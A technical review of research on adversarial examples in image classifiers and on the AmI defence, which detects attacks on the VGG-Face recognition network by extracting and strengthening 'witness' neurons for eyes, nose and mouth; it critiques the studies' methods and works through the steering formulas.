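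Bau and colleagues found the same kind of shift in 2020 when they examined the units most important to each class. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a photograph of a ski resort until the scene classifier labelled it a bedroom. The four units most important to ski resorts, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, fired less, while those most important to bedrooms, including units for beds, sofas and people's heads, fired more.

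They then attacked 1,000 images with various wrong target classes and measured how much each unit's peak activation, its highest value anywhere in the image, rose or fell. On average, the units most important to the source and target classes changed most. Some of the change in the source-class units may occur because a unit that already fires strongly on ski resorts has more activation to lose. This doesn't explain the rise in the target-class units, which presumably had little activation to begin with.

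Kaidi Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, describe this pattern as suppression of the true class and promotion of the target. (Weilin Xu, who developed feature squeezing, is a different researcher.) When an attack changed the prediction from table lamp to studio couch, the "lamp" response in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 weakened and the "sofa" response grew. An early unit for the colour orange also responded less. When an attack changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, the "airplane" response weakened and the "beach" response grew, but an early unit for blue responded well to both versions of the image because sky and sea are both blue. A clearly labelled unit can therefore stay steady under attack because both classes share its concept.

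Promoting evidence for the wrong class seems to matter at least as much as suppressing evidence for the correct one. In one example, Xu, Liu and colleagues restricted an attack to the parts of a flatworm photograph that the network relied on to recognise a flatworm. The attack could still make the network classify the image as a knot, but the largest distortion in any part of the image rose from about 0.25 to 1.2. They attributed the increase to excluding regions where the original attack had added evidence for a knot.

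### Do attacks favour units with clear labels?

These examples could be unrepresentative, since it is easy to notice a lamp unit and overlook hundreds of units without a clear meaning. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the units most sensitive to attack were also more interpretable than average. They attacked the Broden images, the collection with pixel labels used in network dissection, with untargeted PGD. They defined the sensitivity of unit $k$ as

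$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[\,\|M_k(x) - M_k(x')\|_2\,\right],$$

where $x$ is an original image, $x'$ is its adversarial version and $M_k$ is the mask of pixels where the unit fires. Each mask consists of ones and zeros, so the norm is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. If the attack switches the unit on at 300 pixels and off at 100 others, the image contributes $\sqrt{400} = 20$.

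Using masks stops layers with large activations from dominating, but it discards how strongly each unit fires, so a unit that fires twice as strongly in the same place has a sensitivity of zero. The threshold for firing was lower than in the original network dissection, at the top 5% of activations instead of the top 0.5%.

The significance test has four steps:

1. Rank the units in a layer by $v(k)$ and take the top $N$.
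2. Add up their interpretability scores. A unit's score is its IoU averaged over all the concepts in Broden.
3. Draw $N$ units at random many times and add up their scores in the same way.
4. Compute the p-value, the probability that a random set scores at least as high as the sensitive one.

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran the test in four layers of ResNet-152, with six values of $N$ from 10 to 100. In most cases the p-value was below 0.05. The connection was stronger in the two deeper layers and for larger values of $N$. Among the 100 most sensitive units, the labelled ones mostly matched colours and textures in the early layers, while objects and parts became more common in the deeper layers.

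This is reasonable evidence of a connection, but a p-value doesn't show how large the difference is. The interpretability score is also a strange choice because it is an average over all the concepts. A unit that fires only on lamps scores well for one concept and close to zero for over a thousand others, so its average can be lower than that of a unit that loosely matches many things. The score may therefore be higher for units that respond to many labelled concepts than for units with one clear meaning.

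In a second experiment, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested whether the sensitive units contribute to the wrong answer. They switched off ten interpretable, sensitive units among the 2,048 in the network's last convolutional layer and measured accuracy on 1,000 attacked images.

| Units switched off | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy after 10 PGD steps | Accuracy after 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
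| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 10 at random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| 10 sensitive, interpretable units | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

Switching off random units did not help, so these ten units probably account for a disproportionate share of the attack's effect. The comparison has no row for ten sensitive units that lack clear labels, so the improvement could come from the units' sensitivity alone.

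### How much do the other units change?

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, measured both the units that matter to some class and those that matter to none. Bau and colleagues had used changes in peak activation, but Kulkarni and Weng objected that these may reflect particular images, so they averaged the change in activation over all images. They also linked units directly to class names, without first assigning concepts to the units, and included attacks that had failed.

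For each class $c$, they selected the $k$ most important units. They describe two ways of ranking importance, by how much the class's logit falls when a unit is switched off, or by how well CLIP-Dissect matches the unit to the class name. If $A_c(x)$ is the activation of the selected units, the average change is

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[A_c(x + \delta) - A_c(x)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation. Units outside the top $k$ for every class count as unimportant. They ran 50 steps of PGD against five networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different form of adversarial training. The table shows changes as percentages of the original activation.

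| Training method | True-class units, attack succeeded | Predicted-class units, attack succeeded | Unimportant units, attack succeeded | True-class units, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8 | +15.8 | −0.4 | −51.0 |
| NuAT | −62.7 | +56.9 | −2.0 | −84.8 |
| OAAT | −21.5 | +20.3 | 0.0 | −52.4 |
| DAJAT | −44.8 | +46.6 | +0.6 | −39.8 |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8 | +23.3 | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Average | −33.3 | +32.6 | −0.2 | −48.3 |

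The direction of the shift is the same in all five networks, although its size varies more than threefold. Units important to the remaining classes hardly changed on average (+0.2%). Failed attacks lowered the true-class units by 48% on average, more than successful attacks did, so lowering those units was evidently not enough to change the label without also raising another class's units. This comparison is only rough, because the images on which attacks fail differ from those on which they succeed.

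Kulkarni and Weng also report that failed attacks reduced the activations of all units, but this is true only of the averages. In the TRADES-AWP network, activations rose by 13% in units important to other classes and by 4% in unimportant units.

The figure of −0.2% for unimportant units is weaker evidence against AmI's premise than it seems, because $\Delta$ keeps the sign of each change, so increases and decreases cancel. If a unit's activation rises from 10 to 12 on half the images and falls from 10 to 8 on the other half, its average change is zero, even though the attack changed it by 20% on every image. The unimportant units therefore had no common direction of change, but the attack may still have changed them substantially on individual images.

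Part of the pattern also follows almost directly from how attacks work and how units are selected. A successful attack has to lower the true class's logit relative to another class's. If researchers select units because they strongly affect the true class's logit, those units' activations are likely to change when the logit does, especially near the output, where few later layers can alter the result.

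The choice of networks also limits the comparison, because adversarial training changes how units respond to attacks. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their three networks on a mixture of real and adversarial images, with an added penalty on the distance between the two images' representations in the last convolutional layer. Afterwards, specialised units responded mainly to what an adversarial image showed, not to its target class. This is expected, since the penalty directly favoured similar representations. VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. Figures from adversarially trained networks may therefore not apply to a network without such training, such as VGG-Face, the face recognition network that Tao and colleagues used.

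### Changes across whole layers

Measurements of single units can miss changes spread over many units, so Dong and colleagues also compared the whole output of the last convolutional layer. They divided the average distance between an adversarial image and real images of its true class by the average distance among those real images. A ratio of 1 would mean that the adversarial image was a typical member of its true class. For VGG-16 the ratio was 1.26. A similar ratio for the target class was 0.73, so the adversarial image was 27% closer to real images of that class than images of the true class normally are.

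A simple detector could pick up this displacement. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the representations of each class's training images, then measured how probable a new image's representation was under the distribution for its predicted class. The area under the ROC curve was 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. This is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. The attacks were oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector, but the results show that a detector can pick up an attack's effects without labelled units.

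In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) traced how the displacement builds up through a network. They used BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to make 42,000 adversarial images, covering eight classes, for five convolutional networks. They then measured the cosine similarity between each layer's activations before and after the attack, where 1 means the pattern is unchanged except in overall size. Similarity fell increasingly fast with depth. Under BIM and PGD, it came close to 0.2 in the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to find the smallest sufficient perturbation, caused less change.

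They then looked for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units, instead of in single units. Their main method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. A researcher then interprets each pattern by looking at the image regions where it is strong. When they attacked images of fire trucks so that a ResNet18 classified them as taxis, the "windshield" pattern shifted to other parts of the image, and "cabin bottom" fell from first to third in importance. BIM also introduced a new pattern that they could not interpret. This gives some support to AmI's premise, but it is only one example, and recognisable patterns changed too.

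Mikriukov and colleagues also decomposed the difference between a layer's activations with and without the perturbation into directions. Moving the activations along one or two of these directions was often enough to produce the target label, although the target's probability rose more slowly than with the full change. Attacks with the same target shared directions even when they started from very different images. For instance, many of the attacks that changed the labels of vehicles, animals and fruit to "taxi" pushed activations in similar directions.

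They conclude that a few meaningful directions make up most of the change, but their figures are less clear-cut. In ResNet18, it took 11.5% of all possible components to account for half the variance in PGD's changes and 58.3% to account for 90%. Some directions matter far more than others, but a large part of the change is spread across many weaker ones. The factorisation also ignores every decrease in activation, so it describes promotion much better than suppression.

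### Superposition

Recent work offers a reason why many small, seemingly unrelated changes could add up to a large change in a recognisable feature. A network can represent more features than a layer has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present, then the network's reading of it from the layer's activations $h$ is

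$$v_j^T h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^T v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small, because few features are present in any one image and their overlaps partly cancel. But an attacker can choose changes that all push the target feature's reading in the same direction. If 50 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, raising each of them slightly, by 0.2, adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the reading.

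In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best possible attack. For a network that represented 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the calculated optimum, compared with 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the classes separate, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

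Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. The strongest result therefore comes from a network so restricted that its accuracy on ordinary images was only 59%, compared with 89% for the wider one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim that it is necessary.

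Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, perhaps the main one. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In the last stage of a ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 features on average and PGD images activated 351. They expected this rise if PGD works by activating many interfering features together. But FGSM images activated only 128, so not every attack causes a large rise. The autoencoder may also need more features for PGD images simply because their activations are unlike those it was trained on.

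Gorton and Lewis showed that in toy networks, more superposition made attacks more effective and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they were unable to test whether reducing it there would make attacks harder.

### Can AmI's premise still be right?

Superposition suggests one way to reconcile the findings. An attack might produce the wrong label through many small changes in features unrelated to that label, while the largest visible changes appear in units with clear labels. "Sofa" units would then fire strongly because of interference that began elsewhere. Tao and colleagues could be right about how the attack travels through the network but wrong to expect the recognisable units to be unaffected.

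The studies also measured different kinds of units. Bau and colleagues and Kulkarni and Weng selected units for their connection to a class, while Tao and colleagues selected attribute witnesses for AmI. A nose witness, for example, is a unit whose activation changes when someone replaces the nose but stays steady when the rest of the face changes. This procedure doesn't test whether a witness matters to any particular person's identity. The network could rely on other units to tell Isla Fisher from A.J. Buckley.

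The location of the units may matter too. The witnesses for eyes and noses lie mostly in the middle of VGG-Face. Each attribute has up to 17 witnesses in layer conv4_3 but at most four in each of the last two convolutional layers. Mikriukov and colleagues found that attacks change deep layers much more than earlier ones. An attack could therefore barely change many witnesses while greatly changing layers closer to the output.

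Faces also differ from scenes in what separates one class from another. A ski resort has snow and a bedroom has a bed, so an attacker who wants a ski resort classified as a bedroom has an obvious reason to suppress "snow" and promote "bed". Everyone in a face recognition dataset has a nose, so the attacker needs the network to respond as if to a different nose, or to a different combination of features. A unit that only detected whether a nose was present would not need to change. But witnesses are supposed to respond to differences between noses, so they might be the units that an attack on a face would change.

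None of this establishes that the premise is true for faces. Tao and colleagues tested whether the witnesses' activations show that an attribute is present and how often the finished detector flags attacks. They did not measure how attacks change the witnesses. This matters because AmI strengthens these units. If an attack makes the nose witnesses respond as they would to the target person's nose, strengthening them could reinforce the wrong identification. The original and altered networks would then agree, and the detector would miss the attack.

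A good detection rate can't show whether the attack spared the witnesses either, since altering a network's activations may disrupt a fragile adversarial example whether or not it did. A direct test would record the activations of every unit in VGG-Face for a set of photographs, their adversarial versions, and copies with random noise of the same size as the adversarial change. The researcher would divide the absolute change in each unit by how much that unit normally varies, then compare the witnesses with other units in the same layer. Taking absolute values prevents increases and decreases from cancelling.

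The next step would be to rerun the adversarial image with the witnesses' activations replaced by those from the original photograph. If this restored the correct name, but the same replacement in an equal number of randomly chosen units did not, the attack must have depended on the witnesses. If the wrong name remained, the researcher could replace the activations of the non-witness units instead. If that restored the correct name, it would provide the evidence that AmI's premise currently lacks.

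## Finding the witness neurons of a face attribute

AmI strengthens some neurons and weakens the rest, so its performance depends on how it chooses them. Tao and colleagues looked for the witness neurons of four attributes in VGG-Face (the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth) by editing photographs. The procedure needs only ten base images and no retraining.

### Two tests for every unit

The editing requires an outline of each feature. The dlib software library finds the shapes in a photograph automatically, and a person then labels each one as an eye, nose or mouth. Tao and colleagues could have used another network for the labelling, but its mistakes would have made it harder to judge their own method. Researchers can reuse the labelled photographs for other face recognition networks.

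Attribute substitution changes the nose and keeps the rest of the face. The researcher takes a photograph $x$, the base image, and replaces its nose with noses from other people's photographs. If $a^l_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$, the change caused by the new nose is

$$\Delta^l_{j,\mathrm{sub}} = |a^l_j(x) - a^l_j(x_{\mathrm{sub}})|.$$

For attribute $i$, the candidates in layer $l$ are the units that change by more than the layer's median:

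$$S^l_i = \{\, j : \Delta^l_{j,\mathrm{sub}} > \mathrm{median}_j(\Delta^l_{j,\mathrm{sub}}) \,\}.$$

Attribute preservation keeps the nose and changes the rest of the face. The researcher pastes the nose from the base image onto other people's faces and compares each result, $x_{\mathrm{pres}}$, with the base image. This time the test keeps the units that change little:

$$P^l_i = \{\, j : \Delta^l_{j,\mathrm{pres}} \le \mathrm{median}_j(\Delta^l_{j,\mathrm{pres}}) \,\}.$$

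The witnesses are the units that pass both tests, collected from all $n$ layers:

$$W_i = \bigcup_{l=1}^{n} \left( S^l_i \cap P^l_i \right).$$

Tao and colleagues repeated this for ten base images and took a majority vote, so that a unit could not qualify because of one odd photograph.

The formulas treat an activation as a single number, but a convolutional unit outputs a map, and the paper does not explain how to reduce the map to a number. It also describes the vote only for the substitution test. Anyone who wants to repeat the work exactly should follow the code that Tao and colleagues released, which has separate notebooks for editing the images and extracting the witnesses.

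### The logic of the second test

Ideally, a nose witness would change if and only if the nose changed. Substitution tests whether the unit changes when the nose does. The converse, that the nose must have changed if the unit has, is hard to test directly because a researcher can only edit the image and watch the units. Preservation instead tests the logically equivalent contrapositive, that the unit does not change if the nose has not changed.

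The draft that Tao and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS described the two directions as forward and backward causality. Two reviewers objected to the word "causality", and one suggested calling the relation a logical biconditional, which is more accurate.

The equivalence is exact only for statements that hold for every image, and the tests cover only facial features pasted from one ordinary photograph into another. So neither shows whether an attack that leaves the nose looking the same also leaves the nose's witness neurons unchanged.

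### A layer of six units

Suppose a layer has six units, and the researcher looks for nose witnesses with one base image, one substituted image and one preserved image.

| Unit | Base image | Same face, new nose | Change | New face, same nose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
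| E | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The median change under substitution is 0.95 (halfway between 0.4 and 1.5), so A, B and E pass. The median under preservation is 1.25, so A, D and E pass. A and E pass both tests, so they are the witnesses.

Substitution alone isn't enough because a neuron like B would pass. B responds to a new nose but even more to a new face, so it might track something general such as skin tone. Preservation alone would let in D, which stays steady whatever changes. When Tao and colleagues chose witnesses with only one of the tests, the detector raised two to three times as many false alarms.

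The median rule is relative, so about half the units in a layer pass each test however small the changes are, and a layer that hardly responds to noses can still supply candidates. Because each test has its own median, a unit can also pass both when the rest of the face affects it more than the nose does. E, for example, would still have passed if it had changed by 1.0 with the new nose and by 1.2 with the new face. This could happen often, because replacing most of a face will usually change a layer more than replacing a nose. A stricter rule would compare each unit's two changes directly, for example by requiring the change with the new nose to be several times the change with the new face.

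### Why swap a nose instead of covering it?

Replacing the nose with others of different shapes and colours reveals which units respond to the differences between noses. Covering it with a black or white rectangle would be simpler, but Tao and colleagues report that this does not work well. It reveals which units respond to whether a nose is there, and the presence of a nose can't help a network tell people apart because everyone has one.

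Pasting can leave a visible seam around the nose. The second test, preservation, offers some protection against this. Both edited images have a seam and the base image has none, so a unit that detects seams should change in both tests and therefore fail preservation.

Witnesses are selected for responding to differences in an attribute, which also distinguishes them from the units that network dissection labels. A unit that fires equally strongly on every nose, and nowhere else, would have an excellent IoU for "nose" but fail the substitution test, because replacing one nose with another would not change its activation. A unit whose activation depends on the width of the nose could be a good witness even if it fired over most of the face and had a poor IoU.

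Tao and colleagues describe network dissection as one-way reasoning, which they say often picks out units that are related to an attribute but not essential to it. This is slightly unfair, because IoU penalises a unit both for missing noses and for firing elsewhere. More importantly, network dissection compares a unit's activity with the contents of unedited images, whereas witness extraction changes one feature at a time. If noses and mouths nearly always appear together, their effects are hard to separate by observation alone, but a researcher can replace the nose while keeping the mouth fixed.

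*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises network dissection for not showing whether a unit plays its concept's role in the network. Witness extraction doesn't show this either.

### How many witnesses there are

No attribute has more than 19 witnesses in any layer. The table gives the counts for some layers and the totals for all 20, with pooling layers counted separately.

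| Layer | Units | Left eye | Right eye | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| conv2_2 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| conv3_3 | 256 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| conv4_3 | 512 | 15 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 512 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All layers | 13,888 | 72 | 58 | 72 | 104 |

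About two thirds of the witnesses are in the five consecutive layers from conv4_1 to conv5_1. Three early layers have none. Tao and colleagues suggest that layers without witnesses combine features instead of abstracting them. The selection rule may also contribute. In a fully connected layer where most units output zero for any given face, the median change could be zero, and a unit would then pass the preservation test only if its output did not change at all.

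Attributes share many witnesses in the early layers but few in the later ones. In pool2, the same three units are witnesses for the left eye, the right eye and the nose. In conv4_3, the left eye has 15 witnesses and the mouth has 12, with none in common. The two eyes overlap most, as expected for features that look so alike, sharing 25 units, or 43% of the right eye's total. Shared witnesses don't harm AmI, which strengthens all witnesses together, but they make it misleading to call a shared unit a "nose" unit.

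Luck could produce similarly low counts, so they don't show that the tests are very selective. If every unit had an even chance of passing each test on each image, and the vote required it to pass both tests on at least six of the ten images, about 2% of units would qualify, or 10 in a layer of 512. The actual average in layers of that size is about 7 per attribute.

The overlaps suggest that the witnesses are not just due to chance. In conv4_1, one eye has nine witnesses and the other has seven, with five in common. Two random selections of those sizes would rarely share even one. Still, this shows only that the tests repeatedly pick out some of the same units, which might be sensitive to something other than eyes. A reviewer asked how consistent the witnesses were across the ten images and why Tao and colleagues had not used more. The published paper calls ten "empirically sufficient" but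 gives only the final counts. A simple control would be to swap patches of cheek or forehead in the same way and count the resulting witnesses.

### Predicting attributes from the witnesses

Tao and colleagues tested whether the witnesses' activations could be used to detect an attribute. For each attribute, they trained a small classifier on the activations of its witnesses from all layers, using 2,000 images from the VGG Face data, half with the attribute and half without. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the activations of fc7, the last hidden layer, which other researchers had treated as VGG-Face's abstract description of a face. They tested both on separate images from the VGG Face data and on images from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which shows different people.

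| Attribute | VGG Face data: witnesses | VGG Face data: fc7 | LFW: witnesses | LFW: fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 94.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| Right eye | 93.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Nose | 98.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Mouth | 99.0% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The witnesses did better than fc7 in all eight comparisons, although the difference of one percentage point for the right eye on LFW amounts to at most four images and could easily be chance. It is impressive that 58 to 104 units contain this much information, but fc7 is a weak baseline because a classifier with 4,096 inputs and only 2,000 training images can easily overfit. The witnesses also come from many depths of the network, and middle layers may retain visual details that the last layer has discarded.

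Evidence for this second explanation comes from a different network. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) trained classifiers to predict 40 attributes from each layer of a ResNet50 that had learned to identify people. For most attributes, the early layers were competitive with the deeper ones. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers for attributes that can vary between pictures of the same person, such as blur or a mouth's position. In the middle layers, the eight best units did about as well as the whole layer. Tao and colleagues' test would therefore be fairer if it compared the witnesses with an equal number of units from the same layers, chosen at random or by a simpler method.

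The test also measures the wrong thing. Tao and colleagues chose to swap features rather than cover them because the presence of a nose doesn't help to recognise someone, but they then judged the witnesses by whether they reveal the presence of a nose. Telling noses apart is much harder. In Diniz and Schwartz's network, the best layer predicted the label "pointy nose" with 65.3% accuracy and "big nose" with 72.6%. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as a big nose, and even a network trained specifically on such attributes reached only 76.6% and 83.9%. A better test would be whether the witnesses' activations can be used to match two photographs of the same nose among photographs of different ones.

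### Does the network use the witnesses to identify people?

Even a perfect score would not show that VGG-Face relies on the witnesses when it names someone. Researchers have repeatedly found that a probe, a classifier trained on a network's activations, can recover information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information a probe has found and measure how the network's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this method showed that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the task.

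The mismatch can go in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that stood for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. A good probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that a witness affects the model's output, and some of the units that AmI weakens may affect it a great deal.

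Face recognition networks carry information that has little to do with identity. In *ID2image*, Li, Smith and Huber (2023) trained probes on the final descriptors that two such networks produce to tell people apart. From one network's descriptors, the probes could predict whether a person was smiling with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for always giving the more common answer. They could detect glasses with 99.7% accuracy, against a baseline of 94.0%. Li and colleagues call this leakage, because an identity descriptor should not encode such attributes. Diniz and Schwartz had found that glasses and hats were easy to predict in their own network and drew the opposite conclusion, that the network uses accessories as cues because people tend to wear their favourites. Either could be right, because both explanations predict high accuracy.

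Other comparisons also suggest that attribute and identity information can vary separately. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports that the descriptors of four face recognition networks were almost interchangeable for reading attributes and appearance. But when the researchers mapped the descriptors into general-purpose models to name faces, two of them gave the correct name at least three times as often as the other two. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro et al., 2025) reports that networks differ in how much they depend on each attribute, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

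A more direct approach is to remove a feature and measure how well the network still recognises people. *VOIDFace* (2025) did this with a face recognition system that works on separate patches of the face, leaving some of them blank. Performance dropped significantly without the nose. Leaving out either eye usually did no harm, perhaps because the other eye supplied much the same information. VOIDFace is built very differently from VGG-Face, so the ranking may not carry over, but the result shows that a network can get by without a feature that people consider important.

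The same approach would work for witnesses. A researcher could set the nose witnesses in VGG-Face to zero, measure how many people the network still identifies correctly, and compare that with the number after zeroing equally many other units in the same layers. If zeroing the witnesses made no more difference than zeroing the others, the witnesses would respond to noses but have no special role in recognition.

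### Can the method work beyond faces?

Faces suit this procedure unusually well because they all have the same few parts in the same arrangement, and software can find those parts reliably. One of the paper's reviewers thought the idea might apply more widely, but named the choice of attributes as the biggest concern. If an attribute is too broad or too specific, it may have no witnesses, or witnesses that explain nothing. The reviewer suggested trying other sets of attributes, from small edges to whole thirds of the face.

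Another reviewer pointed out that eyes, noses and mouths occupy separate places, and asked about glasses and beards, which overlap with other features. It is hard to replace a beard without changing the mouth and jaw, so the researcher could not tell which of them a unit was responding to. Tao and colleagues report that AmI still detected attacks on images with glasses or beards, although neither was among its attributes, but this doesn't show that the extraction would work for overlapping attributes. The same reviewer considered the need for hand labelling a major weakness and asked how a designer should decide which attributes matter in a new field.

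Swapping parts should be manageable for some objects. For example, a researcher could swap the wheels of two cars photographed from the same side. If the cars were photographed from different angles, the new wheel would not fit, and a unit might respond to the bad fit. Scenes are harder because a bedroom has no fixed set of parts in fixed places. For a handwritten digit or a texture, it is unclear what the parts would be.

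Later tests of AmI have also used only faces. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) both used VGG-Face and the original four attributes. Detectors for other kinds of images, such as ConceptLens, have used human concepts without extracting witness neurons. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) evaluates ConceptLens on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and faces.

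*UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest counterpart for objects, a defence designed for 20 classes such as birds, bicycles and buses. A separate network finds parts in an image, and UnMask compares them with the parts expected for the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "bird" but the image contains wheels, a saddle and a frame, UnMask flags it. In its best result, UnMask caught 96.75% of attacks by an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence, with a false positive rate of 9.66%.

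This avoids having to find which hidden units in the classifier stand for a wheel, because the part detector is a separate network. It still requires a lot of hand labelling, since Freitas and colleagues trained the detector on images in which people had outlined the parts. It also depends on classes having different parts. A bus and a car both have doors, headlights, mirrors and licence plates, so an attack that made the classifier mistake one for the other would leave most of the expected parts in place. Comparing parts would not work for faces, since every face has the same ones.

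## Building the strengthened network and comparing its prediction with the original

Once the researcher has a list of witness neurons, AmI needs no further training. The second network, which Tao and colleagues call the attribute-steered model, has the same weights as the original and differs only in that it modifies the activations between layers.

The changes depend on the image, so nobody can build the steered model once by editing the weights. For each image, the program works through the layers in order:

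1. Compute the layer's activations as usual, starting from the altered activations of the layer before.
2. Take the witnesses in this layer and find the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the minimum of their activations.
3. Weaken every non-witness whose activation is above $\mu$.
4. Strengthen every witness.
5. In a pooling layer, also crop the non-witnesses' activation maps and stretch them back to full size.

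### The two formulas

For a non-witness with an activation $v$ above $\mu$, the new activation is

$$v' = v \cdot e^{-(v-\mu)/(\alpha\sigma)}, \qquad \alpha = 100.$$

The further the unit's activation is above the witnesses' mean $\mu$, the larger the share it loses. At three standard deviations above the mean, the multiplier is $e^{-0.03}$, or 0.97. The formula is unsuitable for non-witnesses below $\mu$, because the exponent would be positive and their activation would increase.

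For a witness, the new activation is

$$v' = v \left(\varepsilon + 1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 1.15, \quad \beta = 60.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a strengthening factor, not the size of a perturbation. The multiplier is exactly 1.15 for the least active witness and increases with activation, up to a limit of 2.15.

Tao and colleagues write that $\alpha$ defines the magnitude of weakening, but a larger $\alpha$ weakens units less. They don't explain $\beta$, as Ma and Ye point out. Ma and Ye first say that a smaller $\beta$ strengthens witnesses more, then say that a larger $\beta$ does. Their first statement follows from the formula. For a witness two standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.18 at the default $\beta$ of 60, 1.37 at 8 and 1.48 at 5. Ma and Ye used the two lower values when they repeated the experiments.

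The six-unit layer from the witness extraction example illustrates both formulas. Its witnesses, A and E, had activations of 5.0 and 2.0 on the base image, so $\mu$ is 3.5, $\sigma$ is 1.5 and the minimum is 2.0.

| Unit | Role | Original activation | Steered, β = 60 | Steered, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | witness | 5.0 | 5.91 | 7.40 |
| E | witness | 2.0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| B | non-witness | 4.0 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
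| C | non-witness | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| D | non-witness | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | non-witness | 6.0 | 5.90 | 5.90 |

F was the most active unit in the original network, but in the steered network A is slightly more active than F. The activations of C and D don't change because they are below the witnesses' mean activation.

At the default setting, the part of the formula that favours highly active witnesses has little effect. In a list of $n$ numbers, the highest can be at most $\sqrt{2n}$ standard deviations above the lowest. No layer of VGG-Face has more than 54 witnesses, so if each unit counts as one number, the gap is at most about 10.4 standard deviations and every witness gets a multiplier between 1.15 and 1.31. Setting $\beta$ to 5 raises the upper limit to about 2.02 and makes differences between witnesses matter much more.

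### Checking the formula against the code

Ma and Ye quote the function that computes the witness multiplier, as they ran it with a $\beta$ of 8:

`return 2.15 - np.exp(-x/8)`

This matches the published formula if `x` is the witness's distance above the minimum in standard deviations, $(v-\min)/\sigma$. The 2.15 is $\varepsilon + 1$, and the 8 is $\beta$. The function returns only the multiplier, which the program must still multiply by the activation. This line has no separate variable for $\varepsilon$, so changing it means changing the 2.15. For example, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.3 requires 2.3.

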